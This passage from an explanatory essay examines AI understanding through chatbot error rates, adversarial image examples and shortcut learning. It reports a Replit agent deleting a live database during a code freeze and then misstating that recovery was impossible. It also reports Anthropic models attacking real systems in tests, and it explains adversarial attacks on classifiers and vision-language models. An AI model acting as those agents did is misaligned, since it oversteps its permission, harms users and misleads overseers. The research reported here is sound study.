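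That account comes from what the hikers said after the rescue, and neither the sheriff nor the rangers have published the conversation. Nick Meyers, the lead climbing ranger, was less critical of Gemini. "It wasn't terrible information," he said in Jefferson Public Radio's *Mount Shasta hikers relied on AI. Their trip ended in a rescue* (2026), adding that the men had made bad decisions. The amount of food may have been about right for eight hours. A careful adviser would have allowed for delays and told beginners when to turn back, but we don't know whether Gemini did so and the hikers ignored it.

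Meyers described two other incidents from the same year in which the chatbot's role was simpler. One visitor carried an AI-generated map that he called "terrible, like really bad". Another was camping in a prohibited area and said ChatGPT had told her she could. A false statement about where camping is allowed is wrong however the visitor uses it, whereas the quality of a packing list depends on the assumptions about the trip.

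### Agents that misread their situation

An agent is a language model that can act as well as write, for example by running commands on a computer. In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He had declared a code freeze, which meant the agent was to change nothing without his permission. It deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives, and then told him wrongly that he could not restore it. Lemkin posted screenshots as the episode unfolded, and Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly called the deletion unacceptable.

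The agent clearly ran the command, but its reasons are uncertain. When Lemkin asked what had happened, it replied that it had "panicked" after a database query came back empty. This is a likely reply to an angry customer, so it is poor evidence of what led to the command. The agent's apology also acknowledged the order it had broken, which suggests that it could process the words "code freeze" well enough but failed to act on them. Replit had made the error possible by letting the agent work directly on live data. Masad announced that the company would separate development databases from live ones.

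Anthropic's models broke into real outside systems in four incidents during cybersecurity tests. The test instructions said that the models were in a simulation with no internet access, but someone had misconfigured the tests and left the connection open. In July 2026, the company thought that the models had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) withdrew that explanation and concluded that the company should not have relied so heavily on what the models wrote about their beliefs.

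The investigators tested that explanation on the most serious incident. They showed fresh copies of the same model each piece of evidence separately, without the preceding context. The copies were much more likely to recognise signs of a real system than the model had been during the task. This suggests that the model could read the evidence but discounted it while pursuing its goal. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning and recklessness. Its report covers its own products, but it has also commissioned an outside investigation. In another incident, the model recognised that its target was a real company but wrongly assumed that the exercise allowed the attack.

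The Replit deletion and Anthropic's incidents look more like failures of caution than of comprehension, if comprehension means being able to interpret the words and signs in front of you. An ability-based account would still count them as partial failures of understanding. Controlled tests are better than incidents for examining whether a model has knowledge that it does not use.

### How often chatbots get the news wrong

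An error rate depends on what counts as an error. Google reported in 2024 that fewer than one in 7 million unique queries produced an AI Overview that broke its content policies. That figure covers harmful or obscene material, so it leaves out answers that are merely wrong. Google said only that the accuracy of Overviews was on a par with that of its older "featured snippets", and gave no number.

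The EBU and BBC study used a much broader definition. In late May and early June 2025, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 30 questions from real audiences. Journalists rated 2,709 answers on accuracy, sourcing, separation of fact from opinion, added slant, and context. They found at least one significant problem in 45 per cent of the answers.

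The most common problem was sourcing, which was significantly flawed in 31 per cent of answers. Some linked to a page that did not support the claim, for example. 20 per cent of answers had significant accuracy problems. Gemini raised the overall figure considerably because 76 per cent of its answers had a significant problem, compared with 30 to 37 per cent for the other three assistants. Nearly all of that difference came from sourcing, and the four assistants were about equally accurate.

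The assistants were asked to use the broadcasters' own material where possible, which most users don't do, and this may have produced more sourcing errors than usual. The judges also worked for organisations with a stake in how chatbots treat the news. The assistants are now old, and they were already improving. In the BBC's own results, the share of answers with a significant problem had fallen from 51 to 37 per cent over six months.

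Most of these problems are weak evidence about comprehension, since a model can understand a story and still link to the wrong page, but a few are harder to excuse. On 30 May 2025, Copilot answered "Who is the Pope?" with Francis, and added that he had died on 21 April. Outdated material explains the first statement, but not why Copilot put it next to the second. Anyone who understood both would have noticed that they conflict. But Copilot may have copied two passages without combining them, and the study doesn't report how often it contradicted itself in this way.

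### How often they mislead voters

Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, a nonprofit called Innovating for the Public Good tested seven chatbots and AI search tools on questions voters ask. In October, 13.9 per cent of the answers about voting logistics were inaccurate or outdated. The researchers judged that errors in 5.9 per cent could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline or going to vote on the wrong day. Across all topics, including candidates and policies, 5.1 per cent of answers contained a clear factual error. These figures come from NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026).

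Error rates depended more on the chatbot than on the question. On voting questions, Claude's answers were wrong or outdated one time in three, Copilot's one in four and ChatGPT's one in ten. When asked about a congressional district in Michigan, Claude gave registration deadlines later than the real ones. Anthropic objected that the researchers had run part of the test through its API, where some safeguards may have been off. The nonprofit had compared the API with the ordinary website and found similar results.

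Forum AI, a company that evaluates models, got a much worse result in the same season. It found at least one factual error in nearly 40 per cent of eight chatbots' answers about the elections, according to UA.News' *Nearly 40% of chatbot responses about elections contained errors*. The two tests used different questions and possibly different standards. The length of the answers could also matter, because at the same accuracy per claim, longer answers are more likely to contain an error. If each claim has an independent probability *q* of being wrong, an answer with *n* claims contains at least one error with probability 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ. With *q* at 2 per cent, about 10 per cent of answers with five claims would contain an error, compared with about 40 per cent of answers with 25 claims.

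Human graders can also miss errors, which would make the reported rates too low. In *Plausibility as Failure*, Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) had people evaluate chatbots' answers in three rounds. As the tasks became denser, the evaluators relied more on surface features and let well-written but wrong answers pass.

Most of the voting errors described in these tests are wrong dates and confused identities. In one of Forum AI's examples, Claude described a North Carolina congressman as a former school superintendent, which was true of someone else. A person who had read an old web page or mixed up two politicians would make the same mistakes, so they are not silly, though they could cause harm.

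### How many invented citations reach the courts

*Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that Charlotin had found 2,334 court cases involving invented material by 23 November 2026. He generally includes a case only if the court found or implied that someone had relied on such material, so an accusation by the other side is not enough. The quarterly count fell during 2026, from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin credits better models and tools for most of the decline, and doesn't think there are that many cases, all things considered.

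The true number is certainly higher. The Volokh Conspiracy's *In One Day (Mar. 31), 17 U.S. Court Decisions* (2026) points out that many fabrications go unnoticed, that judges don't always mention the ones they notice, and that most decisions come from state trial courts, whose rulings are hard to find. Counts for recent quarters may also rise as Charlotin finds more decisions. The count doesn't measure how often chatbots make errors, because each case also requires a person to file the fabrication unchecked, and nobody knows how many filings used a chatbot without any trouble.

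Topaz's team checked 97.1 million references in 2.47 million biomedical papers and counted a reference as fabricated if they could not find its title in any of four large databases. They found 4,046 fabricated references. The rate rose from about 4 per 10,000 papers in 2023 to 56.9 in the first seven weeks of 2026. The team suspects language models but does not rule out other causes, such as businesses that mass-produce fake papers.

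Researchers repeated old test questions on 20 models released between mid-2024 and late 2026 and found that the newest models almost never invent academic references. UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references* summarises their analysis from a report in *Nature*. Topaz says fabricated references could still become more common in print because more people now write with language models, and not all of them use the latest ones. A paper also takes 100 to 200 days to get from submission to publication, so references that appeared in early 2026 often came from 2025 models.

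## Images altered so slightly that people see no change

Researchers can change one detail of a photograph and run the test again, which they can't do with an accident. They take a picture that a network labels correctly, alter its pixels very slightly, and check whether the label changes. A picture altered to mislead the network, in ways that people barely notice or don't notice at all, is called an adversarial example.

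### The ostrich pictures

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) described how changes too small for people to see made AlexNet, then a leading image classifier, mislabel pictures. For each picture, the researchers chose a wrong label and searched by computer for the smallest change that made the network give that label. AlexNet labelled a whole set of altered pictures as ostriches, though it had labelled the originals correctly. The pixels changed by about 0.65 per cent of the brightness range on average. The team found such a change for every picture they tried, in every network they studied.

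Random changes did much less harm. In a test on handwritten digits, designed changes averaging 0.065 on a scale from 0 to 1 made one small network get every digit wrong, but random noise of 0.1 caused no errors. About 20 per cent of the digits altered to fool this network also fooled a smaller one, and the effect carried over even between networks trained on separate halves of the data. This is hard to explain if each network has its own random defects.

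### Small shifts that add up

The simplest explanation comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. Consider a linear unit, which multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results. Its score for a picture **x** is **w**·**x**. If someone adds a small change **η**, the score becomes **w**·**x** + **w**·**η**. Suppose no pixel may move by more than ε. The biggest increase then comes from moving every pixel by exactly ε, up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative. Every pixel now pushes the score the same way, and the total increase is

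ε(|*w*₁| + |*w*₂| + … + |*w*ₙ|) = ε*mn*,

where *n* is the number of pixel values and *m* is the average size of a weight. The change to each pixel stays tiny, but the change to the score grows with *n*.

For example, a colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels contains 3,072 numbers. Suppose a unit multiplies each number by a weight of either 0.1 or −0.1, adds up the results, and outputs "cat" if the total score is above zero and "dog" if it is below. A picture of a cat scores 1. Image files usually store 256 levels of brightness, so on a scale from 0 to 1 the smallest possible step is 1/255, or about 0.004. Moving every number one step, down if its weight is positive and up if its weight is negative, lowers the score by 3,072 × 0.1 × 1/255, or about 1.2. The score is now about −0.2 and the output is "dog", although nobody could see the difference between the pictures.

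If each number moves one step in a random direction instead, most of the shifts cancel out. The score typically changes by about 0.02, which is √3,072 (about 55) times less than with the deliberate shift, and the answer is still "cat". In a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, with weights of the same size, the deliberate shift would change the score by 59.

Goodfellow and colleagues tried this on a classifier that distinguishes handwritten 3s from 7s and is essentially one such unit. Its error rate rose from 1.6 to 99 per cent. They had to shift the pixels by a quarter of their range. People can see a change that large, but they can still read the digits easily.

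A deep network is not linear overall, but it may be nearly linear for small changes. The attacker then uses the gradient in place of the weights. The gradient measures how fast the training loss rises as each pixel value rises, and the attacker moves every pixel by ε in the direction that increases the loss. A single such step made a deeper network misread 89.4 per cent of digits, with an average confidence of 97.6 per cent. Near-linearity would also explain why errors spread between networks, since networks trained for the same task tend to learn similar weights.

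Later tests found that the linear explanation for these errors is incomplete. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, a 2019 paper, directly tested the assumption that networks are close to linear. Many networks are exactly linear within small regions of the space of possible pictures, with different weights in each region. The paper found that the path from an original picture to its altered version crosses many regions, so no single set of weights applies along the whole path. Attacks that recalculate the gradient after each of many small steps also work better than single-step attacks, which would be surprising if the networks were close to linear.

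Goodfellow and colleagues also compared the classifiers to a "Potemkin village" that looks convincing on ordinary pictures but turns out to be fake on unusual ones, and they wrote that labelling test data correctly does not imply truly understanding the task. Their derivation gives this conclusion little support, because the sum comes out the same whatever the weights respond to. A unit that relied on exactly the ears and whiskers that people look at could still change its answer after an invisible shift if its score was close enough to zero. To judge what a network has understood, we need to know which patterns the alterations exploit.

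### Patterns that people do not see

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that the patterns are real properties of the pictures. They define a feature as any number calculated from a picture, such as a measure of how furry it looks. With two classes labelled *y* = 1 and *y* = −1, a feature *f* is useful if *y*·*f*(*x*) is positive on average, so that it helps to predict the label. It is robust if the average stays positive even after someone makes the most damaging small change to every picture. Ilyas told *Communications of the ACM* in 2019 that a floppy ear is a robust sign of a dog because small changes to the pixels do not hide it. A non-robust feature could be a very faint pattern that also helps to predict the class but that a small change can erase or replace.

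To test whether such patterns exist, the team used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32-by-32 photographs in ten classes. For each training picture, they chose another class at random, altered the picture slightly so that an ordinary network assigned it to that class, and changed its label to match. To a person, the new collection looks full of mistakes, such as a clear photograph of a dog labeled "cat". They then trained a new network on only these pictures and tested it on unaltered photographs with their true labels.

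In a second version, the new label depended on the old one. For example, all dogs were labeled as cats. A network that learned from the visible animals would call every real dog a cat and get everything else wrong too. The team repeated both versions on a subset of ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs.

| Training pictures | Correct on real CIFAR-10 photographs | Correct on real ImageNet photographs |
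|---|---|---|
| Unaltered, with true labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, with random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, with one fixed new label per class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give 10 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10. The new network could have learned to recognise real cats only from the altered pictures of dogs, and the alterations were the only catlike thing in those pictures. So the alterations contained patterns that also occur in real photographs of cats.

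Not every adversarial example works this way, as Ilyas and colleagues acknowledged. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment successfully and then separated out a second kind, which they call adversarial bugs. They trained four more copies of a network from different random starting weights. An altered picture that also misled the copies probably exploited a pattern in the data, while one that misled only the original network exploited a quirk of that network's weights. Cropping, flipping or slightly rotating pictures of the second kind restored the right answer about 86 per cent of the time, but the same changes left pictures from a standard attack mislabelled 95 per cent of the time. Many of the very smallest alterations were bugs, while most of the larger ones used patterns in the data.

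The network is therefore responding to something real in the picture. The patterns help it to classify photographs it has never met, whereas LOOK-UP's list of old measurements was no help with a new time. The source of the patterns is less certain. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many belong to things people do see, such as small details of a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. If so, the network uses real evidence about the animal, but in finer detail than we do. The patterns could also be traces of how people took, shrank or selected the photographs, in which case the network would be using a shortcut that nobody can see. The experiment with false labels can't distinguish these possibilities, because both kinds of pattern would help on test photographs from the same collection.

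### How many pictures a network accepts as a cat

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) ask, in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, what else a network would call a cat. They define the network's perceptual manifold for a class as the set of all possible images to which it gives that class a probability above 0.9. To collect samples, they start from random coloured noise and adjust the pixels step by step until the probability of "cat" passes 0.9.

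They then measure the dimension of this set, which is roughly the number of independent directions in which its members vary. Their main measure is the participation ratio, (Σλ)² / Σλ², where λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances along perpendicular axes. If images vary equally along two axes and not at all along the rest, the ratio is (1 + 1)² / (1² + 1²) = 2. If the second variance is only 0.1, the ratio drops to about 1.2, because a direction with little variation adds little to it.

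For an ordinary network trained on CIFAR-10, the participation ratio for each class was about 3,060, out of a possible 3,072. For real photographs of a class, it was about 10. A second measure, based on the distances between neighbouring samples, gave at least 500 for the network and about 20 for the photographs. On ImageNet, where each picture consists of 150,528 numbers, the participation ratio was over 130,000 for the network and about 20 for the photographs.

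The set of images that a network calls a cat extends in nearly every direction, so it passes close to nearly every point, and any photograph of a dog has an image close by that the network calls a cat. Salvatore and colleagues calculated the average squared distance from a random image to a simplified, ellipsoidal set. The distance was about 500 when the set had few dimensions, nearly the same as the average of 512 between two random images. It fell to about 50 when the set had all 3,072 dimensions.

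If this is why adversarial examples exist, networks that resist them better should have sets that are lower in dimension and further from a random image. Both predictions held across 18 networks. But even the most robust networks had a participation ratio of about 250, 25 times that of photographs, and most samples from their sets still looked like noise to people. In one of these networks, a few samples from the classes with the lowest dimensions, including horse, dog and deer, were recognisable.

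The correlation is weaker evidence than it may seem. A network counts as robust only if it has no "cat" images close to photographs of dogs, so robustness and distance are related almost by definition. Training for robustness may also lower the dimension as a side effect. The comparison with people is uneven too, because it compares every image a network labels "cat" with only the cat photographs that somebody took. People would also accept a drawing of a cat, or a cat behind heavy static, so the human set is larger than the set of photographs, though it is hard to believe that it includes images that look like pure noise.

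The researchers found the same problem in CLIP, an OpenAI network that scores how well a picture matches a piece of text. A real photograph typically scores about 0.3 for a simple description. They produced images that looked like noise but scored at least 0.6 for "a photo of a bedroom". They did the same for a string of random letters, and the set of high-scoring images had about as many dimensions as the set for bedrooms. The number of dimensions therefore seems to have little to do with what the text means.

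### How well the best networks resist

The usual defence is adversarial training, in which developers generate altered pictures during training and teach the network to label them correctly. The public leaderboard RobustBench reports each network's robust accuracy, the share of test pictures it still labels correctly under a standard set of attacks. On CIFAR-10, the attacks may shift each colour value in a picture by up to 8/255 of its range, or about 3 per cent. An ordinary network that labels 94.78 per cent of unaltered pictures correctly has a robust accuracy of zero.

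An early adversarially trained network, from 2018, correctly classified 44.04 per cent of altered pictures. The leading network, from 2024, was trained with an extra 300 million synthetic images and correctly classifies 73.71 per cent of altered pictures and 93.68 per cent of unaltered ones. It was still ranked first in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026). With 100 classes instead of ten, the best result on altered pictures is only 42.66 per cent. The scores on altered pictures are upper limits, because a better attack could lower them. For example, one network scored 75.28 per cent against the standard attacks but 73.10 per cent against a stronger one.

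Robust networks are also less accurate on unaltered pictures. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared the leaderboard's networks with normally trained ones of the same or a similar design, and found that the robust networks were on average 7.6 percentage points less accurate on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 points less accurate on ImageNet. Ilyas thinks this loss may not be bad, since the lower figure may be a more realistic estimate of how well a network does if we expect it to recognise things as people do. But robust networks aren't more like people in every way. A team led by Jörn-Henrik Jacobsen found that completely different images can lead a network to the same answer, and that adversarially trained networks seem more prone to this, according to Communications of the ACM.

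Vision-language models, which take images as well as text, also have this weakness. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026), in *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, made subtle changes to images that got GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to describe a different scene, succeeding up to 97 per cent of the time. All three models now have successors. Smaller, openly available models vary widely in how easily they are fooled. In *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026), attacks aimed at a particular wrong answer succeeded more than 45 per cent of the time against one model and about 2 per cent of the time against another. The second model may be robust, or this attack may just not have suited it.

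### What an altered picture is evidence of

An adversarial example is good evidence that the category a network has learned differs from the human one. If people can't tell two pictures apart, either both show a dog or neither does, so a network that confidently labels one "dog" and the other "ostrich" must be using different criteria from people. One pair is enough to establish this. Because the pictures are identical apart from the alteration, the alteration must have caused the error, whereas the cause was in doubt with the bag of crisps.

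An attack's success is very poor evidence of how often the network fails in ordinary use. The attacker searches for a harmful change among an enormous number of harmless ones, and a camera's random noise is unlikely to produce one. The ordinary network on RobustBench is right about 95 per cent of the time on unaltered photographs and none of the time on attacked ones, and neither figure could be worked out from the other. Accuracy under attack matters most where somebody has a reason to cause an error. In 2017, researchers at the University of Michigan put stickers on a stop sign and made a network read it as a 45-mile-an-hour speed limit. People could see the stickers but would still have stopped.

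The search also gives people an advantage, because it relies on the gradient of the network or a similar one, and nobody can calculate a gradient for a human brain. We therefore can't rule out that some tiny change would mislead a person, although experiments in which people judge altered images provide some evidence.

An adversarial example does not show that a network understands nothing about what it classifies. A bank clerk who accepts a good forgery still knows what a banknote is. The network's error is harder to excuse, because a forgery resembles a real note, while a school bus altered so that the network labels it an ostrich looks nothing like one. But anyone who concludes from this error that the network has grasped nothing about buses also has to explain how it recognises so many buses it has never seen before.

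## Right answers for the wrong reasons

A network that labels thousands of new photographs correctly must have learned something the photographs have in common, but perhaps not what its developers intended. A shortcut is a rule that gives right answers on the usual test data but relies on a feature other than the intended one. The football camera that followed a linesman's bald head may have used one. Shortcuts are hard to spot because they give right answers until conditions change.

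### Stars, moons and a clever horse

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020), Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, every star was in the top right or bottom left, and every moon was in the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement. But it had learned to tell stars from moons by position rather than shape, so it did no better than guessing when the position no longer matched the shape.

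At least three rules fit the training pictures. One uses shape, another uses position, and a third counts white pixels, which works because the moons were smaller. Nothing in the pictures indicates which rule people want. All three rules pass the usual test on pictures kept out of training, because those pictures come from the same distribution as the training pictures. To tell the rules apart, someone has to make a test on which they give different answers, for example by moving or resizing the shapes.

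Psychologists met this problem long before deep learning, in a horse called Clever Hans. Hans lived in Germany in the early twentieth century and seemed to understand questions and do sums, tapping out the answers with his hoof. As *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recounts, he was responding to subtle changes in the questioner's face, and he failed when he couldn't see it. Until testers hid the questioner's face as a control, his right answers were equally good evidence that he could do arithmetic and that he was watching people closely.

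### Elephant skin and a photographer's tag

Many researchers assumed that image classifiers recognise objects by shape, as people mostly do. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) first tested this with silhouettes and outlines. The networks did much worse than people, but perhaps only because their training had included no such pictures. The team therefore made 1,280 more natural-looking pictures in which shape and texture disagreed, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. They used only objects and textures that all four of their networks could recognise separately.

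People saw each picture for 0.3 seconds and chose one of 16 categories. Of their answers that matched either the shape or the texture, 95.9 per cent matched the shape. For the networks, the figure ranged from 17.2 to 42.9 per cent. These percentages leave out answers that matched neither, which were common because some of the pictures were hard for everyone.

Texture was nearly enough for the networks' original task. A network limited to patches of 9 by 9 pixels had the right label among its top five guesses for 70 per cent of ordinary ImageNet photographs. Texture is also a less arbitrary clue than a star's position, because an elephant's skin is a real feature of the animal. The networks' mistake was to give texture so much weight that a cat's outline hardly affected their answers.

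Sometimes a classifier relies on a clue that has nothing to do with the object. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, examined a classifier that was good at recognising horses. They divided the classifier's score for each picture among its pixels and displayed the shares as a heatmap. For some horse pictures, the most important area was the lower left corner, which contained a tag naming the picture's source. About a fifth of the horse pictures in the collection had such a tag. When the researchers cut out the tag, the classifier no longer recognised the horse. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari, the classifier's answer changed from "car" to "horse".

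This classifier was a Fisher vector model, an older type than deep networks. A deep network in the same study relied on the horse and rider, and removing the tag hardly affected it. But it used a shortcut for aeroplanes. The network needed square pictures, so the researchers had padded the borders of those that weren't square, and in aeroplane pictures the padding was mostly plain blue. Changing the padding method strongly affected the network's answers.

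### Rulers and X-rays

Medical images contain similar clues, and a shortcut there could harm a patient. In *Association between different scale bars in dermoscopic images and diagnostic performance*, Winkler, Kommoss and colleagues tested a network already approved for sale to detect melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. They added different scale bars, the rulers that show a lesion's size, to images of the same 130 skin lesions. The network still detected at least 87 per cent of the melanomas, according to the study's abstract in Physician's Weekly. But with four of the bars, it cleared at most 43.9 per cent of the harmless lesions, and with one of those four it cleared none.

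The lesions were the same, so the scale bars caused the false alarms. The experiment doesn't establish why. Doctors may measure worrying lesions more often, which would have made scale bars more common in the training images of melanomas.

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) describes a network trained on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). The network's AUC is the probability that it gives a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia a higher score than a randomly chosen one without, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The AUC was 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two institutions, but 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana.

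Pneumonia appeared in 34.2 per cent of the Mount Sinai X-rays and only 1.2 per cent of the NIH ones, so a rule that scores every Mount Sinai X-ray higher than every NIH one does well without using any information about the lungs. About 91 per cent of the X-rays with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai, compared with about 20 per cent of those without it. If we draw one X-ray from each group, the chance that the one with pneumonia is from Mount Sinai and the other is from the NIH is about 0.91 × 0.80, or 0.73, and the rule then ranks them correctly. In another 25 per cent of draws, both come from the same place and the rule is right half the time. Its AUC is therefore about 0.73 + 0.125, or 0.86, which matches the 0.861 that Zech and colleagues measured.

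The team trained a second network to identify the hospital, and it was right for more than 99.9 per cent of the X-rays from these two institutions. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image, but most other parts of the image were also enough to identify the hospital. The pneumonia network could therefore have used this information. To test whether it did, the team made five training sets with the same overall rate of pneumonia and varied only how the cases were divided between the two institutions.

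| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at the NIH | AUC on new X-rays from both | AUC on X-rays from Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

When pneumonia was equally common at the training hospitals, knowing the hospital didn't help with the diagnosis, and the network did about as well on X-rays from Indiana as on those from the training hospitals. The more the rates differed, the better it did on X-rays from the training hospitals and the worse it did on those from Indiana. Only 39 of the Indiana X-rays showed pneumonia, so the Indiana figures are imprecise, but the pattern is hard to explain unless the network was using the hospital as a clue.

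Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, many developers got X-rays of infected patients from one source and X-rays of uninfected people from another, so any consistent difference between the sources predicted the diagnosis perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, built networks in the same way. They used 408 images of infected patients, many from figures in scientific papers, and more than 112,000 NIH images of other people. The networks did well on new images from these sources but lost half their predictive performance on images from hospitals in the Valencia region of Spain.

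Heatmaps highlighted the small markers that show doctors which side of the body is which, because the markers' style differed between the sources of the X-rays. The researchers swapped the markers between the X-rays of an infected patient and an uninfected person. The network's estimated odds of Covid-19 rose about a millionfold for the uninfected person and fell by a factor of about 280 for the patient. As a control, the researchers swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size, which almost never had as large an effect.

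A test at a new hospital doesn't catch every shortcut. DeGrave and colleagues found that the patient's shoulder position affected the networks' answers. They also found that this position differed between infected and uninfected people in much the same way in both collections, so a network that relied on it could do well in Valencia without detecting disease. The Allen School (2021), the team's computer science school at the University of Washington, reports that DeGrave thought it unlikely that hospitals had widely used the models the team studied.

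### Shared words and the word "not"

Language models have taken shortcuts too. In natural language inference, a common test, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first. When it does, the two sentences often share most of their words. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) suspected that models relied on this overlap, so they built HANS, a test of 30,000 sentence pairs in which overlap doesn't predict the answer. For example, "The senator was praised by the clerk" contains every word of "The senator praised the clerk" but doesn't imply it.

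The second sentence follows from the first in half of the HANS pairs. The tested models, including Google's BERT, usually answered that it followed in the other half too. They scored well below chance on those pairs, although they did well on the ordinary test. A model guessing at random would have been right about half the time, so the lower scores show that these models were consistently applying the wrong rule.

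Niven and Kao (2019) studied a harder task, in which a model reads a claim and a reason for it, then chooses which of two further statements connects them. BERT answered 77 per cent of the questions correctly, only three points below people with no training in the task. But it was relying on cue words. Geirhos and colleagues explain in their review of shortcuts that just looking for the word "not" was enough to do better than chance.

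To remove this clue, Niven and Kao added a second version of each question. They negated the claim but kept the wording of both statements, so the other statement became the right answer. Every cue word in the two statements now appeared equally often in right and wrong answers, and BERT's score fell to chance. Someone who had followed the arguments would have changed their answer when the claim changed.

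### Whether medical models look at the picture

BERT and the early X-ray networks are now old. In *MedQA-MM*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for shortcuts in recent vision-language models, using 7,706 multiple-choice medical questions with images. They withheld parts of each question and checked how often the models still answered correctly. They also assembled 1,000 questions designed to be hard to answer by shortcuts.

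| What the models received | Correct on all the questions | Correct on the 1,000 selected questions |
|---|---|---|
| Image, question and options | 62.63% | 26.59% |
| Question and options | 53.96% | 5.21% |
| Image and options | 43.84% | 28.47% |
| Options only | 29.71% | 12.33% |

The scores in the middle column are averages for 13 versions of openly available models. Without the image, their accuracy fell by less than nine points. A high score on these questions is therefore poor evidence that a model can interpret a scan. But it may still be evidence of medical knowledge, since a doctor can often guess the diagnosis from a patient's age and symptoms alone.

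A model that relies on the length of the options is harder to defend. Wang and colleagues found 306 questions in which the right option was noticeably longer or more specific than the others, and had GPT-5.4 edit the options to remove the difference. Accuracy fell by an average of 6.58 points across 17 model versions, some of them versions of GPT-5.4. The models chose the edited wrong options 9.47 points more often and the unedited wrong options 2.87 points less often. If the edits had only made the questions more confusing, the extra errors should have been spread over all the wrong options. But the edits may also have made some options more medically plausible, which would have the same effect.

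Other clues had smaller effects. Accuracy fell by 3.50 points after the team reworded wrong options that were easy to spot because they used words such as "always" or "never". When the team erased arrows, circles and similar marks from 200 images, the accuracy of the smaller GPT-5.4-mini fell by 3.55 points. Some models mentioned the arrows in their explanations but did about as well without them. Doctors use arrows to show each other where to look, so relying on an arrow isn't always a shortcut.

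These losses are much smaller than BERT's fall to chance. Each clue accounted for a few points even on questions chosen because they contained it, so the models must have gotten most of their right answers in other ways.

The scores on the 1,000 selected questions look far worse, partly because the team favoured questions that were difficult and depended on the image. Guessing would get 20 per cent right in one of the three collections they drew on, so a score of 5.21 per cent without the image suggests that they had filtered out questions the models could answer from the text. Of the 70 errors they examined on these questions, they attributed 29 mainly to faulty questions or data, 36 to failures of vision or reasoning, and only two to shortcuts.

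The models in this study have successors, but other researchers were still reporting the problem in 2026. *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* (2026) also concludes that scores on medical tests overstate how well models interpret images. It proposes training the models with pairs of similar images that have different labels, and penalising answers that stay the same when the image changes. *Beyond Classification* (2026) warns that medical image classifiers may still rely on scanner artefacts, image borders and background textures.

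### What a shortcut leaves open

If a shortcut explains a high score, the score is no longer evidence that the system understands the task. Unlike a list of memorised answers, a shortcut works on any number of new X-rays from the same hospitals. Success on new cases, the standard by which EQUATION beat LOOK-UP, is therefore not enough to show understanding. The new cases must also differ from the old ones in a way that makes the shortcut fail.

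The original network could have learned to use shape, but its training did little to encourage it. Geirhos and colleagues repainted the ImageNet photographs in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the label. A network of the same design, trained from scratch on these pictures, classified by shape rather than texture 81 per cent of the time, compared with 22 per cent for the original. A version trained on both kinds of picture, and then again on the ordinary ones, was slightly more accurate on ordinary photographs than the original.

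Changing the training data has helped in other cases too. McCoy and colleagues found that models did much better on HANS after training on similar examples. Some skin images in a public collection contain colour charts, which led a network to make unreliable predictions. According to the editorial *Special Issue on "Advances in Skin Lesion Image Analysis"*, Nauta and colleagues largely removed this shortcut in *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models* by inserting charts into all the images. When Zech and colleagues equalised the pneumonia rates, their network still scored 0.732 in Indiana, so it had probably learned something about lungs.

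The remedy doesn't always work. Niven and Kao also trained BERT on the mirrored questions, and it still did no better than chance. This is stronger evidence against BERT than its use of the original shortcut, because the shortcut was gone and BERT had not learned the intended rule. But the result applies only to BERT with the small amount of training that Niven and Kao could give it on this task.

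People and other animals take shortcuts too. Geirhos and colleagues describe rats that seemed to find their way through a maze by telling colours apart, although rats see colour poorly. The rats were in fact telling the paints apart by smell. A student who memorises a history chapter can do better in a multiple-choice exam than one who has tried to understand it. The first student may be capable of understanding history, but his grade doesn't establish that he does. Geirhos and colleagues likewise advise against crediting a network with a high-level ability when a shortcut would explain its results.

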